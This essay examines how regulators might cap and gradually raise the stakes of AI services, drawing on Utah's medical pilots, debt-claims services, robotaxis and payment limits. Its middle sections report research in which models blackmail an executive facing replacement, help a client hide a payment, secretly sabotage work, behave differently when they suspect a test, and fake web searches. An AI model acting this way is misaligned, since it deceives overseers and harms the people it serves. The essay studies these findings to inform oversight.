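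The same formula can be applied to Utah's original rule for Doctronic, which allowed lighter review after 250 prescriptions. To be 95% confident of no mishap in the next 1,000 prescriptions, the state would have needed to be about 91% sure beforehand that the system had no relevant fault. That much confidence is hard to justify for any system that interviews patients about nearly 200 drugs. Doctors would still have reviewed each renewal afterwards, which might have limited the harm from a fault but would not have made one less likely.

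Bishop and colleagues accept that a complex system based on machine learning is unlikely to be free of faults. A regulator can instead state its confidence that the failure rate is below some very small figure. Clean cases then improve the prediction for a while, but the predicted failure rate can never fall below the figure chosen. If the regulator starts with one failure in 1,000, the method will still predict a rate no lower than that after a billion clean cases, unless other evidence supports a lower figure.

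Strong prior beliefs about safety also shorten testing less than one might hope. If an assessor were 90% sure that automated cars were 100 times safer than the target for road deaths, the required 275 million miles would fall to 69 million. Engineers' confidence has sometimes been badly wrong. Early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

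The method suits small fleets doing simple work in controlled places, such as lorries in a mine. A tight limit on place or task can therefore make the evidence more useful, because it gives a regulator better grounds for its prior belief. A £10,000 limit on debts doesn't simplify the work. The method also handles mishaps badly, because a mishap removes all confidence in the fleet. Even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have one, and an early mishap may only be bad luck.

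### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the system does not change. Strictly, an update starts the count again, because the clean cases belong to the old version. A service that handles 2,000 cases a month and changes its model every month could run for ten years without showing that any one version fails less than 0.15% of the time. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, it would have to go 15 months without an update. A firm that rents its language model from another company may not control when the model changes.

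Restarting the record with each software release would also discourage firms from fixing known faults. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. It evaluates each release separately before putting it on the road. The combined record gives a fair picture of the service's overall effect on road safety, but it is weaker evidence about the latest release.

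A regulator could accept evidence from before an update if the firm showed that the update had not made the system less safe. The old record would then, if anything, understate the new version's safety. For machine learning, the firm's good intentions can't replace a comparison of the two versions, because Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to such a system may make its failure rate rise and fall without steadily reducing it.

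For decisions based on fixed documents, such as a photograph of acne or a completed claim form, the regulator could ask the firm to run the new version on its old cases. If the new version makes the same decision in all 1,250, the whole record applies to it, because every patient would have received the same treatment. If it differs in 12, doctors need to review only those 12. This test works less well for interviews, because the new version may ask a different question and nobody knows how the patient would have answered. The regulator would also need to withhold some cases, since a firm could otherwise train the new version to pass.

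Regulators in some industries rely less on operating records. Western aviation regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take three billion clean hours to demonstrate. For software, they accept evidence that the maker followed rigorous development practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good engineering and independent checks, including statistical tests. An AI regulator could similarly require separate tests before each planned update, and freeze each version for a fixed period except for urgent repairs.

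Whatever evidence from an earlier version the regulator accepts, it should treat successes and failures alike. A firm has an incentive to carry its clean cases over to a new version while dismissing past failures as faults it has since fixed. If the old version's 5,000 clean cases still count, the three cases in which it harmed a patient should count too, unless the firm can show that the new version would have treated those patients differently.

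## Whether performance in small cases predicts performance in large ones

Suppose Garfield.Law handled 30,000 small claims without a serious mistake. That would be excellent evidence that it would handle the next small claim well, but much weaker evidence that it would do the same with the builder's unpaid invoice for £90,000. The larger claim may raise harder questions, and the customer has more reason to fight it. The AI system might also behave differently when it detects that a lot of money is at stake.

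### Harder cases

A £900 invoice usually covers one job, while a £90,000 invoice may cover six months of work, with changes agreed on site, staged payments and a dispute about a leaking roof. These issues affect one another. If the customer withheld a payment because of the roof, who caused the delay depends on whether the builder was entitled to stop work. The same problem arises in medicine, where a patient taking three drugs has three pairs that could interact and a patient taking ten has 45.

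A system's error rate can therefore rise even if its skill stays the same. Suppose it makes a serious error in 0.1% of straightforward cases and 4% of complicated ones, and that each error costs the whole sum in dispute:

| | Small cases | Large cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are complicated | 5% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Average sum in dispute | £5,000 | £90,000 |
| Expected loss per case | £15 | £1,500 |

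The loss per case is about 100 times higher, although the sum in dispute is only 18 times higher.

These figures are invented, but failures do seem to cluster in a minority of situations. *The Shadow Self* (2026) ran 21 AI agents through simulated scenarios and found that a tenth of the scenarios produced about 37% of the risky actions, and a fifth produced 63%. If a licence happened to exclude that worst fifth, the rate of risky actions would fall by more than half. It would rise again once the regulator allowed those cases.

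Escalation also removes hard cases from the record. For example, the rate at which doctors agree with Doctronic's system covers only the renewals that the system recommended. If the company tuned the system to escalate less, the extra renewals would come from requests that this rate doesn't cover.

Reporting complicated cases separately would make it possible to compare them with similar cases, much as Waymo adjusts for its cars' heavy use of busy streets. But a small-claims service may handle too few complicated cases for a clean record in them to prove much.

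The value of a claim is only a rough guide to its difficulty, so a good record on small claims probably carries over to large but simple ones, such as a £90,000 debt that the customer has admitted in writing.

### Opponents with more to lose

Most small debt claims meet little resistance. The Law Gazette reported that courts in England and Wales issued 368,000 judgments between April and June 2026, 94% of them by default. The share was 91% at the start of 2023, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

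These figures cover claims of every size, but nearly half of the money claims in the last quarter of 2025 were for less than £500. Registry Trust's *Q1 2026 Summary* (2026) reports that 45% of consumer judgments in England and Wales were for less than £500.

The 94% figure overstates how often claims go unopposed because it excludes claims that end without a judgment, such as settled claims. The share of claims that defendants contest is a better measure. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports 571,250 new claims in the same quarter. Defendants contested 82,000 claims, about 14% of that number, and 12,000, about 2%, went to trial. These percentages are approximate because some of the defences and trials belong to claims from earlier quarters.

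If Garfield's 600 claims followed the national pattern, a clean record would be much weaker evidence about contested claims than about claims in general:

| Claims | Number | 95% upper bound on the failure rate if none failed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 0.5% |
| Defended | 84 | 3.5% |
| Tried | 13 | 21% |

In the other 516 claims, nobody on the other side was looking for mistakes.

People are more likely to check the evidence closely when more money is at stake. According to the Ministry of Justice, both sides had lawyers in only 25% of defended money claims in late 2025, compared with 87% of defended damages claims. Claim size explains only part of this difference, since insurers often pay for the defence in injury claims. But in an ordinary debt case above the £10,000 limit, a customer who wins can often recover a solicitor's fee, and so has more reason to pay someone to look for weaknesses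 in the builder's account.

Large sums also attract fraud, and in a legal service the client may be the one committing it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated a founder winding up his company, with GPT-5.5 working as an agent on his laptop. At his request, it sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

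In a neighbouring run, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so the example doesn't show how often such failures would happen, but it does show a weakness that thousands of honest creditors with £600 invoices would never expose. A fraudster who found it could also use it again and share it with others, whereas honest clients make mistakes without looking for the system's weak points.

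### What retraining can fix

Small mistakes may still be useful, because developers can tolerate them and learn from them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano develops this idea in *Low stakes alignment*, where he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behavior over a long period. Developers can then train the system on the decisions that come up, without having to foresee every difficult one. When a new kind of case appears, the system may do badly for a while, but they can retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

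Christiano also states this as a mathematical goal. Let ρ be the most that one decision can matter, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total shortfall, compared with one that always tried to do the right thing, should grow no faster than:

ρ × k × √T

If the number of decisions quadruples, the total shortfall doubles, so the average shortfall per decision halves. A stakes cap lowers ρ, and faster retraining lowers k. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this form for simple models but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly.

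The argument depends on someone being able to tell good decisions from bad ones. A default judgment on a debt that nobody owed looks like a success, and retraining on it would teach the system to repeat it. The argument also depends on AI systems being unable to corrupt their own training or quickly seize resources. Even then, Christiano warns, things could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" if people didn't understand what the systems were doing.

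Retraining can correct only the behaviour that developers see. A system might draft honest claims for small sums but be willing to mislead the court to win £1 million. Under a £10,000 limit it would produce no dishonest claims, so its developers would have nothing to correct. They would first see the dishonesty in a £1 million claim, where a single decision matters a great deal and Christiano's argument no longer applies. He treats preventing catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem that is harder to define.

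### When a model recognises a test

At least one AI model has behaved differently when it concluded that its situation was real. In 2025, Anthropic put models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them, and gave them evidence that he was having an affair. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a version in which Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test. It concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those (about 59 of 107). It concluded that it was in a test in 64.8% of runs, and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those (about 21 of 324).

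The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail. As Anthropic acknowledged, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Claude may have chosen blackmail first and then described the scenario to match. The scenario was also contrived to leave few other options, and no model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals. The result is a good reason to doubt that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well in use, though it doesn't give reason to expect blackmail from debt-recovery software.

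In later experiments, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 that represent being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Because the researchers intervened directly, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the gap in 2025, and the effect was much smaller than that gap might suggest.

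A regulator can't tell whether a model thinks it is being tested just by reading what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that their internal representations of being tested could differ from what they wrote. Telling a model that a situation is real doesn't help much either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that had been told they were in deployment still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested.

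That study also suggests that models sometimes misbehave as a performance for researchers, in which case tests could make a model look worse than it is. The evidence is mixed. Lynch and colleagues gave 12 models 20 runs each in a simulated AI laboratory, where an agent had objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test and four of the eight where it didn't, a difference too small to mean much. Ten of the other 11 models never secretly sabotaged the work.

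*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes in simulated dilemmas where breaking the rules would help agents complete a task. The agents ended with a harmful action 70.3% of the time when the possible consequences included deaths or major losses, and 88.2% of the time when the worst consequence was a minor fine. If licensed systems behaved this way, their record in small cases would overstate how often they would act harmfully in large ones.

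Other results are mixed. *ContextAdapt* (2026) found that, averaged over all its scenarios, models behaved appropriately 93.7% of the time at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. But in one set of scenarios, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. A regulator therefore can't apply a standard correction to a low-stakes record, and would have to test each system on the work it will do.

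Testing a system on large cases raises the problem of recognition again. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that developers probably don't yet deploy models on many high-stakes tasks, so a model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test. A stakes cap adds to the grounds for suspicion. If a system's instructions limit it to claims of up to £10,000, a £90,000 claim looks like a test.

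### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Safety engineers have argued about a similar question for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. If the proportions are stable, a factory's managers can estimate the risk of serious injuries by counting minor ones, and can reduce both by preventing the minor ones.

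Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. The standard example is BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. The refinery's injury rates had been improving, but preventing falls and cuts does not show whether a tower is overfilling with fuel. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken the improving injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

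The triangle is more convincing when small and large accidents have the same cause. If workers keep dropping tools from a scaffold, it is largely a matter of luck whether a spanner hits the ground, a foot or someone's head, so counting dropped tools is a sensible way to estimate the danger.

If an AI service that handles debt claims calculates interest wrongly, the same fault can cost £9 on one claim and £900 on another, so small claims are a cheap way to find it. Small claims may not reveal mistakes in dealing with expert witnesses, because a service whose claims never involve experts could have a perfect record and still deal with them badly. A regulator should therefore sort minor errors by cause before using them to predict serious ones.

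### What carries over

Much of the work on a claim is the same whatever the sum. A system has to read an invoice, identify the right defendant, check whether the claim is too old and meet the court's deadlines. Thousands of small claims test these skills thoroughly, and fixing a fault in any of them also improves the handling of larger claims. A service's record on small claims is therefore some evidence of how it would perform on large ones.

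Cases just above and just below a limit can be almost identical. A decorator owed £10,100 probably has the same paperwork and the same sort of customer as one owed £9,900. If a service's error rate is the same for £2,000 claims as for £9,000 ones, that suggests it will be similar for £11,000 claims, but shows little about £90,000 ones. The comparison is less reliable if many creditors have reduced their claims to fit under the limit. The court's rules also change at £10,000, so two similar debts can lead to quite different lawsuits.

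The best-known evidence about starting with low stakes comes from graduated licensing for new drivers, which American states adopted widely from the mid-1990s. A teenager first drives with an adult, then alone but usually not late at night or with several young passengers, and later gets a full licence. The restrictions work like a stakes cap because they keep beginners out of the situations where they are most likely to have a fatal crash.

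In a 2011 *JAMA* study, Scott Masten and colleagues compared fatal crashes across the United States from 1986 to 2007. The stronger graduated licensing schemes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers than having no graduated scheme, but 12% more involving 18-year-olds. Not every study has found the increase at 18.

The fall in crashes at 16 is good evidence that the restrictions contain harm, but weak evidence that they teach people to drive, because the researchers counted crashes per teenager, not per mile. A 16-year-old who stays at home at night can't crash, but doesn't get better at driving in the dark. If the main benefit were learning, drivers should still have been safer at 18. One possible explanation for the increase in crashes at 18 is that some teenagers waited until then to get a licence, when the restrictions no longer applied, and so started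 with less practice.

A good record under supervision can also be misleading. Researchers led by the US National Institutes of Health put cameras in the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia. The teenagers' rate of crashes and near misses was about eight times higher in their first three months with a licence than in their last three months as learners. They no longer had an adult beside them, and they were choosing for themselves when, where and how fast to drive.

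New drivers improve quickly once they drive alone, but an AI system may not learn anything from its cases unless its developers retrain it. The regulator might therefore learn a good deal about the system from a year of cases below the cap without the system itself changing.

### Shadow running above the limit

A regulator can get direct evidence about large cases without letting the system decide any. In shadow running, the system works on real cases silently while humans make the decisions that count. To find out how a debt service would handle claims between £10,000 and £25,000, a regulator could arrange the following:

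1. Several law firms supply every such claim they receive over six months, with their clients' consent, so that nobody can pick the easy ones.
2. At each decision, the system gets the information that the solicitor had at that moment. The firm stores its answer with the time, before anyone knows how the claim turns out.
3. The solicitor doesn't see the answer, so it can't influence the case.
4. Where the two differ, independent lawyers judge both answers without knowing which is which. They also check a random sample of the cases in which the two agreed, because both could be wrong.

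Reviewing how the system handles large claims would show how often it makes serious errors, how often it escalates, and whether either rate rises with the size of the claim. If reviewers found no serious errors in 300 large claims, the upper bound on the error rate for such claims would be about 1%. Reviewing small claims, however many, could not establish that bound.

OpenAI has tried something similar on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and later compared the results with what happened after release. The full study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

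The forecasts were useful, but their accuracy varied. Across three of the releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change since the previous release did about as well overall. The worst forecast, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it happened in 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, so a regulator should require the shadow system to have the same tools and instructions as the live one.

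Using real cases also makes a model much less likely to recognise that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. For regulators that have to invent cases, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes how to make them more convincing by having the target model criticise drafts of the simulation.

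The shadow cases have to resemble the ones the system will handle. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For the same reason, replaying small claims would be a poor substitute for replaying large ones.

Shadow running works best for single decisions, such as whether to renew a prescription. A lawsuit is a long exchange, and the real one follows the solicitor's choices. If the system would have sent a harsher letter in week two, nobody knows how the customer would have answered, so the rest of the file can't show how the system would have handled the case. OpenAI had this problem with coding agents, whose later steps depend on what their earlier ones did. It used a second model to imitate the responses of the agents' tools, giving it a copy of the code and records of past responses.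 Another model then picked the imitation as the real thing 49.5% of the time, almost as often as if it were guessing. But a simulator can't test how an angry customer would respond the way it can run a piece of code to see what happens.

In a medical trial, if the silent system spots a dangerous interaction that the doctor has missed, someone should warn the patient, even though that spoils the comparison. The regulator would need to set a rule before the trial starts for when to give such warnings, and count each one as a case in which the system did better than the doctor.

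A shadow trial will usually miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. A shadow trial of large debts might have only a few hundred cases. It also can't show how opponents would respond to the system. Nobody tries to deceive software whose answers have no effect, so fraudsters will start looking for its weaknesses only when it handles real claims for large sums.

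## How limits are raised, held and withdrawn

Even a good shadow trial leaves some doubt about how a service will handle large cases when its decisions count. A regulator who raises a limit therefore also needs a way to lower it. The rules for both are best settled before the service opens, because anyone who has seen the results can tell which pass mark would produce the outcome they want.

### What a complete rule contains

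Suppose Garfield.Law had a formal £10,000 cap and wanted to take on debts of up to £25,000. The regulator would need to decide what to measure, who measures it, what counts as a pass, who makes the decision, what to relax and what would bring the old limit back. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published answers to most of these questions for pilots in which AI systems diagnose and treat patients, such as Nolla's acne service:

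| Part of the rule | Utah's answer |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Agreement with doctors, missed hard stops, escalations and complaints |
| Who measures it | Two independent doctors at first; the company reports monthly and quarterly, and outside auditors examine its decision logs |
| Pass mark | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases |
| Who decides | The company applies to the state |
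| What the state relaxes | The timing of review, then the share of decisions that doctors review |
| What triggers a return | A critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event, which the company must report within 24 hours; doctors then review every case again |

When a company passes, the state relaxes only the review. The company still prescribes the same creams to the same kinds of patient, so if the rate of harm then rises, the lighter review is the most likely cause. Doctronic's original plan would have made the cause harder to find, because it increased the number of patients and reduced review at the same step.

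Utah's public rules deal better with sudden failures than with gradual decline. One severe injury brings back review by doctors, but no published threshold does so if the AI's rate of agreement with doctors slips from 97% to 90% over six months. Doctronic's legal agreement provides a slower remedy if the company fails to meet its obligations. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can ask for fuller reports and a plan, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. The office's director can also tighten or loosen a limit by amending the company's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division.

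A return to full review also requires enough doctors. If a service handled 10,000 renewals a month and each review took five minutes, it would suddenly need about 830 hours of doctors' time, or roughly five full-time doctors. A company that had let its reviewers go would have to turn patients away, and the regulator might hesitate to order the return to full review.

### How hard a pass mark is to reach

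Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah, faces higher pass marks than Nolla, which makes first diagnoses and needs only 95%. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's published 91% would miss both marks. A higher mark makes sense for renewals because doctors should seldom disagree about renewing a stable prescription, whereas they can reasonably disagree about which acne cream to try.

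In practice, Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If the cases are independent, its chance of passing depends on its true agreement rate as follows:

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 3% | Almost none |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

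These tests are demanding, but allowing retries would weaken them. A system with a true rate of 99% would fail the second stage slightly more than half the time, but would have an 84% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Utah says that a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. A complete rule would also specify how many more attempts the company gets and whether it must change the system first.

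### Earning autonomy skill by skill

Utah now counts Doctronic's prescriptions separately for each group of medicines. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) goes further and proposes that an AI agent earn autonomy separately for each skill. For example, a debt-recovery service might request default judgments on its own while a solicitor still approved its replies to defendants.

Their agent first observes, then drafts work for a person to review, then produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally acts alone. To move up a stage, its correction rate (the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct) must be below a fixed ceiling and lower than three batches earlier. If a reliable automatic scorer exists, enough of the outputs must also score well. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion needs no authorisation and happens as soon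 as the correction rate rises too far or the agent meets cases that are too unfamiliar.

The formula as written requires an agent's correction rate to fall, so an agent that never needed correcting would never be promoted. If a reviewer stopped paying attention, the correction rate would fall even if the agent had not improved, and this would count towards promotion. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend planting errors to check that reviewers are still looking. Their small pilot tested how well the system scored and restored the quality of its outputs, not whether promoted agents did less harm.

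Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose similar rules for robots. Each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site, and a good record in a hospital doesn't count towards permission to work in a private home. To earn a moderate level of autonomy around people in an institution, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It must also have followed its fallback procedure at least 98% of the times something went wrong, and have no unresolved injuries or near misses.

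Eide and Holt present these figures as unvalidated proposals, and 400 hours is a small sample. The rule allows one intervention in that time, but a robot that really needed two would still have a 41% chance of passing. By the rule of three, 400 hours without an injury is also consistent with a rate of about one injury every 133 hours.

A robot that fails to maintain its standard automatically drops one level. A near miss or minor injury suspends its permission, and a serious injury revokes it. It makes sense for demotion to be quicker than promotion, because the delay from a mistaken demotion is less serious than the injury a mistaken promotion can cause. However, automatic penalties give a company a reason to hide a near miss. They work best when a sensor or an outsider detects the event, or when the penalty for hiding it is much worse than for reporting it.

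### Cruise

Two California agencies licensed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided where and how its cars could operate without a human driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether Cruise could charge passengers.

The CPUC approved Cruise's paid driverless service on 2 June 2022 in *Resolution TL-19137*. The approval covered a fleet of 30 cars on select streets in San Francisco, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and at up to 30 mph. Cruise could not carry passengers in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in hail, sleet or snow.

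Six months later, Cruise applied to expand the service, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145*. In the draft approval, the commission said it was encouraged by Cruise's safety record. San Francisco replied, in comments published by its transport agency, SFMTA, that this conclusion "lacks foundation". The city complained that the commission proposed to approve the expansion only because Cruise had submitted a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan. The commission had adopted that test long before any driverless cars were on the city's streets. In effect, Cruise had to submit an acceptable plan, but its record of driving at night did not have to meet any particular figure.

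On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise carry paying passengers in driverless cars throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days, several of the cars stalled and blocked traffic, and another collided with a fire engine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. This partial restriction was sensible because fewer cars would cause fewer blockages during the investigation.

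At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian near Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 19 mph, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching nearly 8 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

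Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. They played a video of the crash over a poor internet connection but didn't tell them that the car had dragged her. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and did not receive the full video until ten days after that first meeting. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging themselves, and blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators. Cruise's written report to NHTSA, the federal safety agency, also left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a US$500,000 criminal fine.

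On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company's cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's passenger service the same day. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The 2022 limits would have done less to prevent this crash than they might seem:

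| 2022 limit | How it applied to the crash |
|---|---|
| 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | The crash happened half an hour too early, but could just as easily have happened at 10.30 |
| Select streets | The permitted streets largely avoided the busy downtown area where it happened |
| 30 mph | Both the impact and the dragging were well below this speed |
| 30 cars | A smaller fleet would have made such a crash less likely in any given month |

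Even the limits on hours and streets might not have kept this car off the road, because they applied to Cruise's paid passenger service. The car was empty, and Cruise also held a DMV permit for driverless testing. None of the limits would have corrected the software's decision to pull over, or made Cruise tell regulators about it. The main benefit of a smaller fleet would have been more time to find the fault before it hurt someone.

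### Waymo

In February 2022 the CPUC (2022) announced permits for Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides with a safety driver. IoT World Today's *AV companies can charge passengers for rides under limited circumstances* (2022) reported that Cruise could operate only at night and at up to 30 mph, while Waymo could operate at any hour and at up to 65 mph in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties. Cruise then removed the driver under its narrow conditions. Waymo ran a paid service in much wider conditions before removing the driver, so its record covered more of the service it would later provide without one.

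Waymo received its permit for paid driverless service in San Francisco in August 2023, on the same day that Cruise received its wider permit. In March 2024 the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, including motorways. Waymo didn't open motorway rides to the public until November 2025, so for about 20 months the company's own limit was stricter than the regulator's, as with Garfield. Also in November 2025, the DMV approved a much larger area, from the Bay Area to Sacramento and from Los Angeles to San Diego.

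Waymo has had faults too, and recalled its software several times:

| Recall | Cars | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup truck |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Cars drove past stopped school buses |

These recalls corrected the software without removing the cars from service for long, and California did not suspend Waymo's permits over them. That is reasonable when engineers can identify and fix a fault quickly, but the school bus fault was harder to fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 violations, several of them after Waymo had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. This would have removed most of the danger by keeping the cars off the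 road for only a few hours each school day, but Waymo refused, and Texas law prevented the city from imposing such a limit itself.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. The company's low injury rate is a good reason not to suspend an entire service over one such crash. Regulators suspended Cruise after a worse injury, but Cruise had also failed to disclose details of its crash, so they could no longer rely on its reports to decide whether the cars were safe.

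### Contactless cards

The British limit on contactless card payments has a much longer record. It lets people pay without entering a PIN, and so caps what a thief can spend in one transaction:

| Date | Limit per payment | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | £10 | |
| 2010 | £15 | 50% |
| 2012 | £20 | 33% |
| 2015 | £30 | 50% |
| April 2020 | £45 | 50% |
| October 2021 | £100 | 122% |
| March 2026 | Each provider sets its own, or none | |

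A cumulative limit applied as well. After the 2021 increase, banks had to ask for a PIN either once payments since the last check reached £300 or after five payments in a row, depending on which test they used. A thief could therefore spend at most about £300 under the first test, or £500 under the second, before needing the PIN. With only the £100 limit per payment, a thief could have kept spending up to £100 at a time indefinitely.

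Annual contactless fraud rose from about £20 million in 2019 to about £40 million in 2023. But spending grew faster, so fraud fell from about 2.5p for every £100 spent to well under 2p. The total shows how much people lost, while the rate shows whether each pound spent became riskier. Neither figure isolates the effect of the higher limit, because people also started using contactless for far more purchases and on their phones, which can check a fingerprint or face.

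Public health concerns, as well as evidence about fraud, led to increases in the contactless limit. The industry raised it to £45 early in the pandemic so that shoppers would touch fewer keypads. Since March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority has let banks and payment firms choose their own limit, provided they judge the risk of fraud to be low.

The record of contactless card limits supports raising a limit in steps, but contactless fraud is unusually easy to manage. Customers can spot a strange payment on a statement, and banks can block the card and usually refund the loss. The firms that set the limit therefore pay for most of their mistakes. Letting prescribing or debt services choose their own limits would be much riskier, because a prescribing company may never hear about a patient who bled after taking a drug it prescribed, and a debt service may owe nothing to a defendant it wrongly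 pursued.

### Why economists favour a moving limit

Economists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which a firm wants to expand a technology that might be harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask which rule protects society best when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns about the danger or how much risk it is willing to take.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a technology that is either beneficial or harmful and whose expansion is irreversible. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is less cautious, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm. They find that the best guarantee against the worst case is a hard limit that the regulator moves as its own evidence changes, with no tax or subsidy below it.

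A simplified example shows why. Suppose each case is worth £10 to society if an AI service is safe. If it is harmful, 10,000 cases do £50,000 of harm in total, and the harm quadruples whenever the number of cases doubles. If q is the probability that the service is safe, and nobody expects to learn anything more, the best number of cases is:

10,000 × q ÷ (1 − q)

A firm that receives all the benefits but pays for half the harm would choose twice as many:

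| Probability that the service is safe | Best for society | Best for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4,300 cases | 8,600 cases |
| 50% | 10,000 cases | 20,000 cases |
| 90% | 90,000 cases | 180,000 cases |

Suppose the regulator puts the probability that a service is safe at 50% and sets the limit at 10,000 cases. If the firm privately learns that the probability is only 30%, it will stop at 8,600, and a regulator with the same information would want it to stop there too. If the firm asks to go beyond 10,000, the regulator can't tell whether it has strong evidence of safety or is just less cautious, because even a firm with no new evidence would want 20,000. The regulator should therefore wait for evidence it can check itself before raising the limit. A subsidy below the limit would make matters worse, because it could keep the firm expanding after bad news.

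Some dangers appear only with time. If a blood thinner causes bleeding after six weeks, enrolling twice as many patients won't reveal it any sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add this kind of learning to the model and find that the regulator should cap how far the firm can expand in each period. They also find that, of the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, only this one never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway through. This matters because a regulator that is likely to give in later can't credibly promise a strict rule now.

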